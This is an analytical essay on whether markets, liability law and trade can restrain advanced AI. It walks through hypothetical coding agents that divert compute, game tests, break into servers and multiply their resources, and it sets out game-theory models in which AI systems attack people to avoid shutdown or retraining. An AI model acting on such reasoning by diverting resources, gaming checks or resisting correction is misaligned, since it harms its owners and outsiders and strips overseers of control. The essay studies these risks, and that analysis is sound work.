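# Can competitive markets check the risks of advanced AI systems?

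## What a market would have to do to check an AI system

Developers of advanced AI now sell systems that write software, run searches and handle business tasks with little supervision. Some economists and AI researchers argue that competition can help limit the risks of such systems. They say powerful firms behave tolerably because customers can leave, rivals can undercut them, and no single planner holds all the knowledge or power. Similar forces, they argue, could restrain powerful AI systems. Others answer that prices never reflect the most serious harms, and that competition pushes developers to rush.

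People on both sides use "the market" to mean different things. Sometimes they mean that customers can buy from another company, sometimes that software pays for the computing time it uses, and sometimes that one powerful AI system restrains another. They also want the market to prevent different harms. An AI system might waste an afternoon of computing or disable a court system, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

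### A software firm and its coding agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, money or computing capacity on someone's behalf. Suppose a software firm rents one from a developer to write a billing program, and pays for 1,000 hours of computing time a month at $4 an hour. The agent spends 900 of those hours on the program and the other 100 on scoring well in performance tests, in ways that do nothing for the program. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses a similar software firm to explain how AI agents might respond to prices; the figures are illustrative.

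The 100 hours are an example of diversion, which is when an AI agent uses its owner's resources for a task the owner did not authorise. An agent that spends 100 hours failing to fix a bug costs the firm just as much, but it has not diverted anything. Diversion also happens in practice. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the training of one such agent, records that the agent used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency, which no one had asked it to do.

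The usual explanation for this behaviour is misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its owner or user wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to an incomplete contract. No contract covers every situation, so a contractor can keep to its terms and still fail the client. Similarly, a developer cannot specify a reward for everything an agent might do. If the developer rewards passing tests because good software usually passes them, the agent may learn to pursue passing tests rather than writing good software. The goals of an agent trained by machine learning are also hard to identify, so people can know that it is optimising something without knowing what.

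A misaligned agent will not necessarily divert time from the program to test scores. The program brings in income, and each hour spent on test scores reduces it. If the agent gives some weight to that income (because, say, it funds the agent's own computing budget), it has a reason not to divert time. Price discipline is the restraint on diversion that comes from the income the agent would lose.

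Runaway behaviour means an AI system gaining resources or acting on its own aims faster than people can correct it. Suppose the coding agent uses its 100 diverted hours of computing time to earn money online, rents more time with the proceeds and doubles its hours every week. After four weeks it has 1,600 hours, more than the firm rents, and the firm has only just received its monthly invoice. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses a related scenario, loss of control. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarises this as a scenario in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control can be expensive. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* lists conditions that include the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

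### Three kinds of competition

Competition could bear on the coding agent through its developer, through its own earnings or through other AI systems.

Developers compete for customers. If a firm rents an AI agent to write a billing program and the program arrives late or broken, the firm can rent an agent from another developer next month. A developer that loses enough customers has a reason to train a better agent. This pressure acts on the developer and affects the agent only when the developer retrains, restricts or withdraws it. It also begins only when a customer notices that something is wrong. Developers also compete to be first, and this competition becomes a race when spending time or money on safety lowers a developer's chance of winning.

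AI agents can compete with one another for work and resources, in which case prices affect the agents directly. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) sketched such an arrangement. The owners of processor time and storage charge each piece of software for what it uses. The software passes the cost on to whatever it serves, perhaps with an added fee, and the final user pays for everything. Under this arrangement, an agent that spends a tenth of its hours on test scores has to charge about 11 per cent more for the same useful work, and should lose jobs to an agent that does not.

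*Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) argues that agents built on language models can now take part in markets, though they are unusual participants: they respond in milliseconds, anyone with access to the code can copy them exactly, and their operators can start or stop them as demand changes. A programmer who loses a job still has to pay rent, but whether lost income matters to an agent depends on what goals it pursues and who decides whether it keeps running.

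Rival AI systems might also hold one another back as rival states do, even if nobody buys anything. A state may leave its neighbour alone because the neighbour, perhaps with allies, can resist. Other AI systems might likewise guard computing capacity against a system that tried to seize it. This works only if the rivals are strong enough to resist and independent enough not to share the same faults, which might keep them from trying. Rivals can also stop competing and act together against buyers' interests without an explicit agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which separate pricing algorithms, playing repeated price-setting games, settled on prices above the competitive level.

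One of these forms of competition can exist without the others. If fifty software firms all use agents that are copies of one developer's model, the agents may compete hard for jobs, but the firms have no other developer to turn to, and no independent system constrains the agents. Two governments with equally powerful AI systems could hold each other back without having any customers. Good evidence about one form of competition may therefore be of little use in judging another.

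### What a price contains and what it leaves out

A price signal is a price from which buyers and sellers can learn how scarce something is without learning why. If an hour of computing time rises from $4 to $5, the cause may be a power cut at a data centre or a film studio renting processors in bulk. A software firm that rents computing time doesn't need to know which. It drops the jobs that are worth $4 an hour to it but not $5, and the hours go to someone who values them more. Hayek's case for markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) centres on how little people need to know to respond to prices in this way.

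The price of computing doesn't depend on what the computing is for. An hour costs $4 and looks the same on the invoice whether the agent spends it on the billing program or on test scores. The firm has to detect diversion in other ways, such as by noticing that the program is late or reading the agent's logs. Prices can also be distorted when AI agents do the buying. Agents will sometimes misjudge what their owners want, and Hadfield and Koh point out that these mistakes don't distort prices as long as each buyer is too small to move the market and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. If many agents favor the same marketplace, their bias may distort prices.

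Now suppose that once a month the agent breaks into another company's server to look for answers to its tests, and that company spends $5,000 on repairs each time. The repair bill is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it, so the price of computing doesn't include it. The total cost is $9,000 a month, but the firm pays only the $4,000 for computing.

The firm could prevent both the waste and the break-in by paying an engineer $600 a month to watch the agent's logs. But the engineer would recover only 100 hours worth $400, leaving the firm $200 worse off, so the firm does not hire one. Other firms with the same figures make the same choice. This is an equilibrium, a situation in which no participant gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and in this case $600 of monitoring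 would have saved $5,400. If a court made the firm pay for the repairs, hiring the engineer would be cheaper than going without one.

A market can also have more than one equilibrium. For some settings of Pinter's model, the same economy can settle at very little diversion or a great deal, depending on what agents expect of one another.

### Three kinds of harm

Buyer harm falls on the customer or owner. In the example, it is the $400 of lost hours plus whatever a late or faulty billing program costs the firm. The firm has a motive to respond, and it can complain, demand a refund or leave. Competition among developers can limit buyer harm without much help, provided that the buyer can see the harm. That is difficult when an agent produces bad software that scores well on tests.

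Third-party harm falls on outsiders, such as the company with the broken server, which bought nothing from the developer and so has no business to withdraw. It needs a court that awards damages, a regulator, a tax on the harmful activity, or a bargain with the firm in advance. Once one of these is in place, the harm has a price, and firms can respond to it as they respond to the price of computing. Pinter cites a real case of third-party harm, the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

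Outsiders are easier to protect when a market runs inside a computer. *Markets and Computation* points out that activity there need not affect software that has not consented to it, and that a computer system can make a forbidden act impossible, where human law can only punish it. A coding agent with an internet connection is not confined to such a system.

Institutional harm disables the courts, markets or states that could hold a developer liable or take away its business. Suppose that the break-in spreads and knocks out the payment network that banks share, or that AI systems come to control so much of an economy that no government can enforce a judgment against them. The developer may still owe damages, but no one can collect them. Customers also can't threaten to take their business elsewhere if no market is working. Lawsuits and lost sales check developers by penalizing them after harm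 occurs or by leading them to expect a penalty. Institutional harm removes both the penalty and the reason to expect it, so any safeguard against it has to act before the harm occurs.

One incident can cause all of these harms at once, which is partly why people arguing about "the cost of AI accidents" are often talking about different harms. A developer might refund the software firm in full, leave the server's owner to pay for its own repairs, and have no way to address the harm to the payment network.

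### From Hayek to the formal models

The idea that markets might govern software is older than the current AI industry. Hayek wrote against central planning in 1945, arguing that prices let people use knowledge that no one person has. In 1988 Miller, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Drexler, at MIT, applied the argument to computing, though they were more concerned with using complicated machines efficiently than with any danger from them. Danger became the focus in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog over whether an AI system could improve itself so fast that it would take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson expected many competitors, bound together by trade and law, while Yudkowsky expected one system to get far ahead of the rest.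 Yudkowsky also feared that even a group of AIs would coordinate to exclude humans from their legal systems, which would be an institutional harm.

Economists have since built formal models of parts of this dispute. Hadfield and Koh's 2025 survey describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If no one can reliably tell well-functioning machines from mutants that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. In 2026 work that Pinter lists, Chassang asks whether alignment with human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development. Pinter's own model is about how market prices affect an agent's incentive to divert.

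### The claims to test

For a market to check the coding agent, someone has to notice the harm or feel its effects. That has to reduce the income or power of someone who can change what the agent does, or affect the agent's own decisions. This all has to happen while a correction is still possible. Whether AI markets meet these conditions depends on three claims, and evidence could disprove any of them.

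1. Prices restrain misaligned agents. An agent that diverts resources gives up income, and the loss weighs enough with it to keep diversion small. The claim is false if agents go on diverting large amounts at market prices, whether because they put little weight on income or because the unauthorised task is worth more to them.

2. Developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Through lost sales, damages, insurance premiums or fines, a developer bears most of the cost of buyer harm and third-party harm, and so has reason to spend money on preventing them. The claim is false if outsiders regularly go without compensation, or if the likely damage is larger than anything a developer could pay.

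3. Rival AI systems stay roughly equal in power and independent. No system gets far enough ahead to override the rest, and their faults and aims differ enough that they neither fail together nor collude. The claim is false if one system pulls away faster than others can catch up, if systems from different developers turn out to make the same mistakes, or if they cooperate with one another against the people they work for.

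## The argument from dispersed knowledge

Economists who expect markets to limit AI systems often start from Hayek's 1945 essay, which was about human planners. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could get that information. He argued only that planners know too little to plan well. This leaves open whether an AI system in the board's place would also know too little to take over the economy, although that may seem to follow.

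### What a planning board cannot know

Hayek argues that each person knows only a few of the facts about what people want and what resources exist, and that people's beliefs often contradict each other. He grants the planners that if someone knew all the facts, finding the best use for everything would be a problem in logic.

Hayek allows that a panel of experts might hold the best knowledge of general rules, such as those of science, but he is more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which tramp steamer is about to sail half empty. A foreman knows that a machine is idle, or that there is spare stock to draw on if deliveries stop. A planning board cannot collect such knowledge as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what should be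 done. Conditions also change daily, and Hayek says the board's task would be far less formidable if plans could stand for years.

So the person on the spot has to make the decision. But the foreman knows only the workshop, not the rest of the world, where almost any event might affect what the workshop should make. Hayek uses the market for tin to show how little the foreman needs to know about these events.

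Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. A few people know about it directly and move tin to where it is now worth more. Tin becomes more expensive for everyone else, so they use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too. People who have never bought tin begin to use less of those substitutes, and then less of the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though nobody ordered them to and hardly any of them know whether a mine closed or a factory opened.

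Hayek doesn't claim that the result is perfect, and he says the system works less well when prices are rigid. He also concedes that it is "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same solution, which matters for arguments about AI. His objection is that no single mind has all that information. Even a mind that did would need something like prices, a number for each resource showing how much it matters to the whole plan, or it would have to rework everything after each small change.

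### Competition as a way of finding things out

Hayek extended the argument in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He argued that competition between firms, like a sporting contest, is worth its considerable cost only because people don't know beforehand the facts that decide the outcome. In his view, people learn by competing which things are scarce, and even which things are goods, though economic theory often takes both as given. Much of their knowledge is an ability to spot opportunities, which they could not describe to a government agency and can use only when prices show them where to look.

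Competition does this partly by disappointing people's expectations. A firm that expected to sell 1,000 units but sells only 100 changes its plans, and so do its suppliers. Hayek calls this negative feedback, in which a system responds to an error by reducing it.

He also contrasts a market with an organisation, in which only the managers' knowledge affects decisions and every member has to serve the same ranking of aims. A market can draw on what all its participants know, while they pursue aims that differ and often conflict.

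Hayek admitted that nobody can test this theory in the cases where it matters, since the tester would need to know in advance the facts that competition is supposed to find. People can still compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't, and he thought the historical record strongly supported the theory. No comparable record exists for economies in which AI systems make many of the decisions.

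### Two conclusions about AI

The strong version of the argument holds that no single AI system could know enough to dominate an economy. *Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, states it bluntly. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) first published the essay in July 2016. It argues that even a superintelligent AI could not control the world, because nobody can capture and assess all the information that people generate in millions of economic decisions. It adds that chaotic physical systems magnify tiny disturbances, so even an omniscient machine could not predict the weather the day after tomorrow, let alone subdue an angry humanity. The weather is a poor example, because forecasters who are far from omniscient predict it two days ahead well enough for people to plan around.

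*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a critic's essay, summarises a newer form of the argument that relies less on omniscience. On this view, some systems are so complex that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them and watch. Expertise is also scattered around the world, and much of it is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully put it into words. No amount of intelligence can simply rediscover it. If this is right, a very capable system would still have to act, wait and learn from the results, which would slow it down.

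The modest version depends on many people deciding separately, not on any limit to what an AI system can know. Suppose fifty software firms each choose how to reward their coding agents, and one rewards only passing tests. Its programs score well and then break, its customers leave, and the other forty-nine firms can see what went wrong. If one authority had chosen that reward for all fifty, every firm's programs would break and there would be no better firm to copy. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes a similar point about losses. An entrepreneur who bets wrongly loses his own capital, whereas a society that dismantles its price system cannot undo its bet. Drago, who also builds on Hayek's essay, attributes the success of markets to participants having both competing and complementary goals.

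At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, has adopted the argument. It writes that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and privately held, and that anyone gathering knowledge for a centralised intelligence faces the same difficulty (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2026).

### Can AI move local knowledge to headquarters?

Both versions depend on Hayek's premise that local knowledge stays local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this premise, and they use a model of ownership to show what would follow.

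The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. Each can make an effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then split the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the group over every order in which the parties might join. Ownership matters because a manager who owns the ovens could still earn something without head office, and so gains more from making the effort.

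Two numbers describe the business. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's extra effort yields when head office directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the ordinary yield that the manager could get without head office, from 0 to 1. Apart from a term that is the same under either arrangement, the manager's incentive is λ/6 if head office owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the manager owns one. Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when

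λ > 1 + 3α.

Head office always has a stronger incentive when it is the owner, so this condition is sufficient, though not necessary, for central ownership to be better overall. If a manager could get a fifth of the yield alone, central ownership is sure to be better once coordination raises the yield by more than 60 per cent.

Now suppose that a café is useless to anyone who lacks the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that the manager cannot pass this knowledge on. Head office would then gain nothing from owning the ovens, and the manager would lose the incentive that ownership gives. Local ownership is therefore better whatever the value of λ, which is Hayek's conclusion derived as a theorem.

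AI changes the result in two ways. One is codification, which turns what the manager knows into data that head office can own. Software can already read old paper records, learn working habits from transcripts and sensor data, and find patterns that no person could list. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use Hayek's own examples to argue against him. They claim that managers at Walmart's headquarters, with detailed sales data and machine learning, can now know more about surplus stock and half-filled trucks than a local shopkeeper. Once the manager's knowledge can be transferred, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

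The other channel is processing capacity. A head office that has all the data may still be able to attend to only some of its cafés. With N similar cafés, of which head office can handle K, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at a fifth, λ has to exceed about 6.2 if head office can handle only two of them. That would be an extraordinary gain from coordination. If AI lets head office handle all ten, a λ of about 1.25 is enough.

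The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of all three, mostly in retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers there came to choose what each store stocked. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

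This evidence fits the predictions but only weakly supports the claim about AI. Most of it concerns databases and satellite links, and retail was also changing in other ways, including through waves of acquisitions by private equity funds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends need not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also mention Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small shop for the AI developer Anthropic and failed to make a profit.

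AI can also move knowledge outwards, from headquarters to local businesses. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, Goldfarb points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, and that headquarters has already written many of the local decisions into a manual. An AI system that gave a restaurant owner the skills of a marketing department might make the headquarters unnecessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but they expect central control to keep its advantage where local businesses depend heavily on one another. The model does not determine which kind of knowledge AI will move faster.

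Goldfarb also doubts that a model of the firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. A café chain that controls every oven from one office still buys flour at the market price and can still lose customers to a rival chain. Even if every prediction came true, planners would be larger but would still operate within a market rather than replace it.

### Knowledge that comes from exchange

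Many of Hayek's defenders reply that the exercise misreads him. Minton's working note, *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, distinguishes two readings. On the computational reading, the economy contains too much information for a planner to gather and process, and a powerful enough computer would solve the problem. On the epistemic reading, much of the information comes into existence only when people trade with something at stake, so a planner that abolished trade would lose the source of its data.

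In Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, the economist Kiesling points out that people asked without context what they would pay for a can of sparkling water probably won't know. They find out when they face the choice, such as at an airport where the can costs $1.99 and a nearby water fountain is free, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day. Firms, too, may not know what they can sell until they offer it. The Cosmos Institute describes how Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 although its market research had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) quotes the economists Tupy and Boettke, who argue that prices, too, form in the market. They arise from competitive bidding and entrepreneurs keep revising them, so a computer cannot collect them like facts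 about the physical world.

Hayek puts this a little more cautiously. He says that without competition certain facts "would remain unknown or at least would not be used", which covers both existing facts and facts that trade creates.

The part of the reply that concerns tacit knowledge has become weaker. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that learning the theory of the motorcar could never replace a driver's skill. The Cosmos Institute, which quotes him, concedes that self-driving cars now perform very well, but maintains that judging a borrower's character is a different kind of task. Minton notes the worry that each time software acquires another supposedly tacit skill, defenders of the argument switch to citing the skills that remain.

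The part about the Walkman holds up better, because it doesn't depend on any weakness in machines. No data set contains the sales of a product that nobody has tried to sell. An AI system could launch the product to find out whether it sells, but then it would be taking part in the market as Sony did. The presence of many AI systems may even make an economy harder to plan. The University at Buffalo has published a discussion arguing that a planning AI would have to account fully for what all the other AIs do and think.

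So the epistemic reading gives good reason to doubt that an AI system could replace markets and do as well, but no reason to think it would do badly within them.

Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, accepts part of each side's case. Kiesling criticised him, based on a Twitter thread, for treating Hayek's problem as one of computing power. In the article, however, he says that Hayek was concerned with the creation of information as well as its use, and that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with this kind of knowledge. He asks whether markets will continue to use dispersed knowledge when a few large companies lead AI development and much of humanity may get its information from the same model. He still wants decentralisation but thinks that preserving it may require regulation, although people have often cited Hayek to oppose regulation.

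### Running an economy and seizing one

Acemoglu also gives the best counterexample to the strong version. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s, and he argues that they died because Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, not because he failed to compute the right allocation. Taking the grain required much less knowledge than planning Ukrainian agriculture well, which would have required knowledge of soils, weather, tools and the habits of many villages. Stalin needed to know roughly where the grain was and to have armed men to send.

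Hayek considered planners dangerous despite their ignorance. When he wrote *The Road to Serfdom* in 1944, he had in mind the Soviet Union under Stalin and Germany under Hitler, as the economists Bowles, Kirman and Sethi recall on VoxEU. He feared that such rulers would destroy individual liberty, so he could hardly have thought that knowing too little would keep them from power.

Kiesling nevertheless suggests that local knowledge, if it matters as much as Hayek thought, will reduce or prevent some, if not all, of the harm from concentrated power. Hayek's own account counts against this, because he held that people benefit from what they alone know only if the decisions that depend on it are left to them or made with their cooperation. A farmer who knows a field better than anyone else gains little from that knowledge if someone takes the harvest.

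An AI agent seeking resources would also need far less knowledge than a planning board. The runaway coding agent, which rents more computing time with what it earns online, only needs to know that an hour costs $4 and that it can earn $8 with one. It doesn't need to know why anyone pays $8, just as the users of tin don't need to know about the mine. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) stresses that this part of Hayek's argument doesn't depend on computing power. It applies to a misaligned agent as much as to a human buyer. The more efficiently prices summarize the state of the world, the less such an agent has to find out for itself.

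Sabotage takes even less economic knowledge. To disable a payment network, an agent needs to find a fault in software that the banks share, but it doesn't need to know what their customers want. Knowledge of the fault is local, and an outsider may not have it, but an agent with an internet connection can search for it. A thousand copies of the agent, each probing a different bank, would be more like Hayek's people on the spot than like a central planning board.

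Defenders of the strong version can answer that seizing an economy is easier than keeping it productive. The CEI essay says that humans would make poor slaves and that a truly superintelligent AI would work this out. That could restrain a system whose aims depended on a flourishing human economy for years, but not one whose only aim was to acquire computing capacity, or one that did damage as a side effect of another task. A failed takeover could also cause harm. An AI system that tried to take over a power grid might fail because it misjudged how engineers would respond, and still leave a city without electricity.

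The remaining part of the strong version is the claim that some plans to seize power would fail because other people's reactions are hard to predict. This is plausible, but Hayek's argument gives no way to estimate how many would fail or how much harm they would do first. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's essay makes a similar point about governments, that complete central planning may be impossible, but a state with sensor networks, machine vision and language models could plan far more than states do now and cause significant damage in the process.

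### When separate decisions correct mistakes

The modest version survives these objections because it does not depend on AI systems being ignorant. Its weakness is that it needs many decision-makers who decide independently. If the fifty software firms all rent copies of one developer's agent, and that agent has a mistaken objective, every firm has the same problem and none has a sound program to compare with its own. Acemoglu's worry about a single model informing much of humanity is the same problem on a larger scale. And if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that AI makes central control more efficient, competition itself will tend to reduce the number of independent decision-makers.

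Hayek's negative feedback corrects a mistake only if whoever made it bears the loss. It works on the firm with the broken programs because its customers leave. It does not work on an externality such as the server break-in, because the firm does not pay for the damage. Some researchers want to design markets for AI agents that charge such costs to whoever caused them, which implies that ordinary prices will not.

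Even when the feedback arrives, it can make an error worse. Bowles, Kirman and Sethi accept most of Hayek's economics but point out that traders who draw information from prices have a reason to act on what they think others know. If an asset's price rises, some traders will infer that someone has good news and buy it, which raises the price again. Each buyer may act sensibly while the price moves further from the asset's value. AI agents that learned from one another's trades could push a price away from that value in the same way within seconds.

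Spreading decisions more widely also gives more people the means to do harm. Goldfarb, who is more hopeful about decentralisation than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, warns that giving many people access to powerful AI could lower the barriers to cyberattacks and advanced weapons. A central authority can impose one bad objective on everyone, but among a million independent users, a single one with a very bad objective could carry out an attack despite the good judgement of the rest.

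Discovery through competition depends on some people failing and others learning from it. This works for software crashes, late deliveries and wasted computing time, where a failure does little damage and firms can try again next month, but institutional harm can leave the other firms with no working market in which to apply the lesson.

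## The argument from law, ownership and trade

Competition depends on courts that enforce contracts and protect property. Hanson argues that the same law could keep powerful AI systems peaceful, and that this matters more than their goals. His argument depends on even well-informed AI systems gaining more by trading under a law they share with people than by breaking it.

### Hanson's lawful competition

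Hanson made this case in a 2023 Quillette article, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, arguing against a petition for a six-month pause in AI research and Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite shutdown. He expects capable AI to arrive through something like ordinary capitalism, and his reasoning has six premises.

1. Many organisations supply AI systems, and the best system in each area has many competitors that are nearly as good.
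2. Change is mostly gradual, even when it is fast. Single inventions rarely changed everything at once, even during the industrial revolution.
3. Developers and customers roughly choose the values an AI system acts on, and its everyday behaviour shows them what they have chosen.
4. Developers and customers bear most of the cost of a bad choice. They therefore have reason to monitor their systems and to test them in unusual situations.
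5. Where a failure would hurt outsiders more, liability law can make the responsible organisation pay, perhaps with compulsory insurance.
6. AI systems will obey the law for the reasons people mostly do. Hanson thinks these are fear of punishment and disapproval, more than altruism.

Under these conditions, Hanson says, the worst failures would resemble a manager stealing from a company's owners, or a military coup, and such events usually don't threaten the rest of the world. His argument works well for failures like the manager's theft. If the coding agent wastes 100 hours, for example, the software firm pays for them and can watch the agent more closely or rent another. But the argument doesn't fit a coup well, because a coup harms people throughout the country. Plotters who succeed can also take over the courts, so liability law can do nothing about this institutional harm.

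The fourth premise also assumes that tests find the fault. Hanson grants that AI systems may deceive people when they can get away with it, but he replies that people do too, and that firms already test for this. He also expects AI systems that manage complex work to collect what economists call agency rents, the gains an agent can keep because the owner can't see exactly what it is doing. Owners would limit these rents with incentives, as they do for human managers. Some people fear that agency rents would grow with the gap in intelligence between agent and owner, and Hanson replies that there is no support for this in the economic literature. But that literature is about human agents and owners, whose abilities differ much less, so it would be unlikely to contain such evidence even if the fear were correct.

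In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that people should worry less about what AI systems value. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a country with useful work, cheap goods and little crime, and would be unlikely to survey the inhabitants' values first. Similarly, Hanson argued, while robots are about as capable as people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are far more capable, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, but they can live well among strangers who respect their property.

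*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that trade is a poor substitute for shared values. It grants that being able to buy from the world economy is good, but argues that it would be far better if the world economy wanted above all to please you. This is true if developers know how to build AI systems that want this. If they don't, Hanson's argument is more useful, because it offers a way to live with AI systems whose goals differ from ours. One commenter on Overcoming Bias wondered why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other good values too. In Hanson's later account, robots don't have to value the law, as long as they expect to be worse off if they break it.

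### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, agree that shared law could keep the peace, but they argue that present law makes conflict more likely. An AI system is now its developer's property. If the system shares only 40 per cent of the developer's goals, the developer has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it if it could have one that shares 80 per cent instead. Either would prevent the old system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, police and courts will side with the developer, so the system also has a reason to disable everyone who might help the developer. The developer benefits from the shutdown, but most of the risk falls on other people, which makes that risk an externality.

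Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, have in mind AI systems that are at least partly misaligned, can anticipate what people will do, and might win a conflict with them but can't be sure of it. People can switch off weaker systems and may pose no threat to much stronger ones.

The model is a game with two players, people and AI systems. Each can either attack the other, which means permanently preventing it from pursuing its goals, or ignore it. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack by people. The table lists the AI systems' payoff first.

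| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

AI systems do better if they attack, no matter what people do. If people attack, fighting back is worth 1,000 to the AI systems instead of 0, and if people ignore them, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 instead of 3,000. People face the same numbers, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

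Only the order of the payoffs matters here, and it depends on assumptions about war. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. They acknowledge other possible models, including ones in which each side would prefer peace if it could trust the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

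Threats of punishment wouldn't deter an AI system that already expects its owner to shut it down, because it would have nothing more to lose from a fine or a prison sentence.

### Why a right not to be harmed may fail

An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be harmed, which would bar developers from deleting them or changing their goals without their consent. Developers could still make the systems work for them all day. People would then choose between exploiting AI systems and leaving them alone, and AI systems would choose between obeying and attacking.

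Salib and Goldstein suppose that this right moves 1,500 from people to AI systems when people exploit and AI systems obey. The AI systems then get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI systems alone. This outcome is therefore a peaceful equilibrium.

It fails if the numbers change slightly, however. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the right would have to move more than 1,000 to the AI systems to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave people with less than 2,999. People would then do better by leaving the AI systems alone, and the AI systems would do better by attacking them. With the other payoffs unchanged, the right can work only if a surprise attack is worth more than 4,000, so it fails when attacking is less tempting.

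Under this arrangement, people would put themselves at risk if sympathy led them to stop exploiting AI systems, because an AI system could then get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking, compared with 3,000 by remaining peaceful.

AI systems would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Everything the right gives them is taken from people, so people would always be tempted to withdraw it. People would be more tempted if they expected AI systems to grow stronger, because a war would be easier to win now than later. An AI system that foresaw this would attack first, and people who expected that attack would strike even earlier.

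### How repeated trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Companies already have these rights, even though they are also not human and pursue their own goals.

An ordinary sale shows what a contract does. The buyer and the seller each end up with 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't. If one of them cheats, by taking the goods without paying or the money without delivering, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so two strangers would not trade. But if a court can enforce the contract, cheating yields only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word.

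People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce smaller bargains, such as one in which an AI system invents a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and they can keep making new ones, whereas an attack would permanently end the trade.

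Trade worth 3 a round adds up to 5,001 after 1,667 rounds, slightly more than a surprise attack is worth. People no longer need to give anything up to keep the peace, so AI systems have less reason to expect them to break it.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But with their numbers, discounting can make attacking the better choice however many rounds there are. If each round counts for a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Attacking therefore becomes the better choice once the two sides discount the future by more than about 20 per cent a year if they trade daily, or about 3 per cent if they trade weekly. The chance that trade will break down counts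 towards these limits too. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to grow over time, which would raise the limits.

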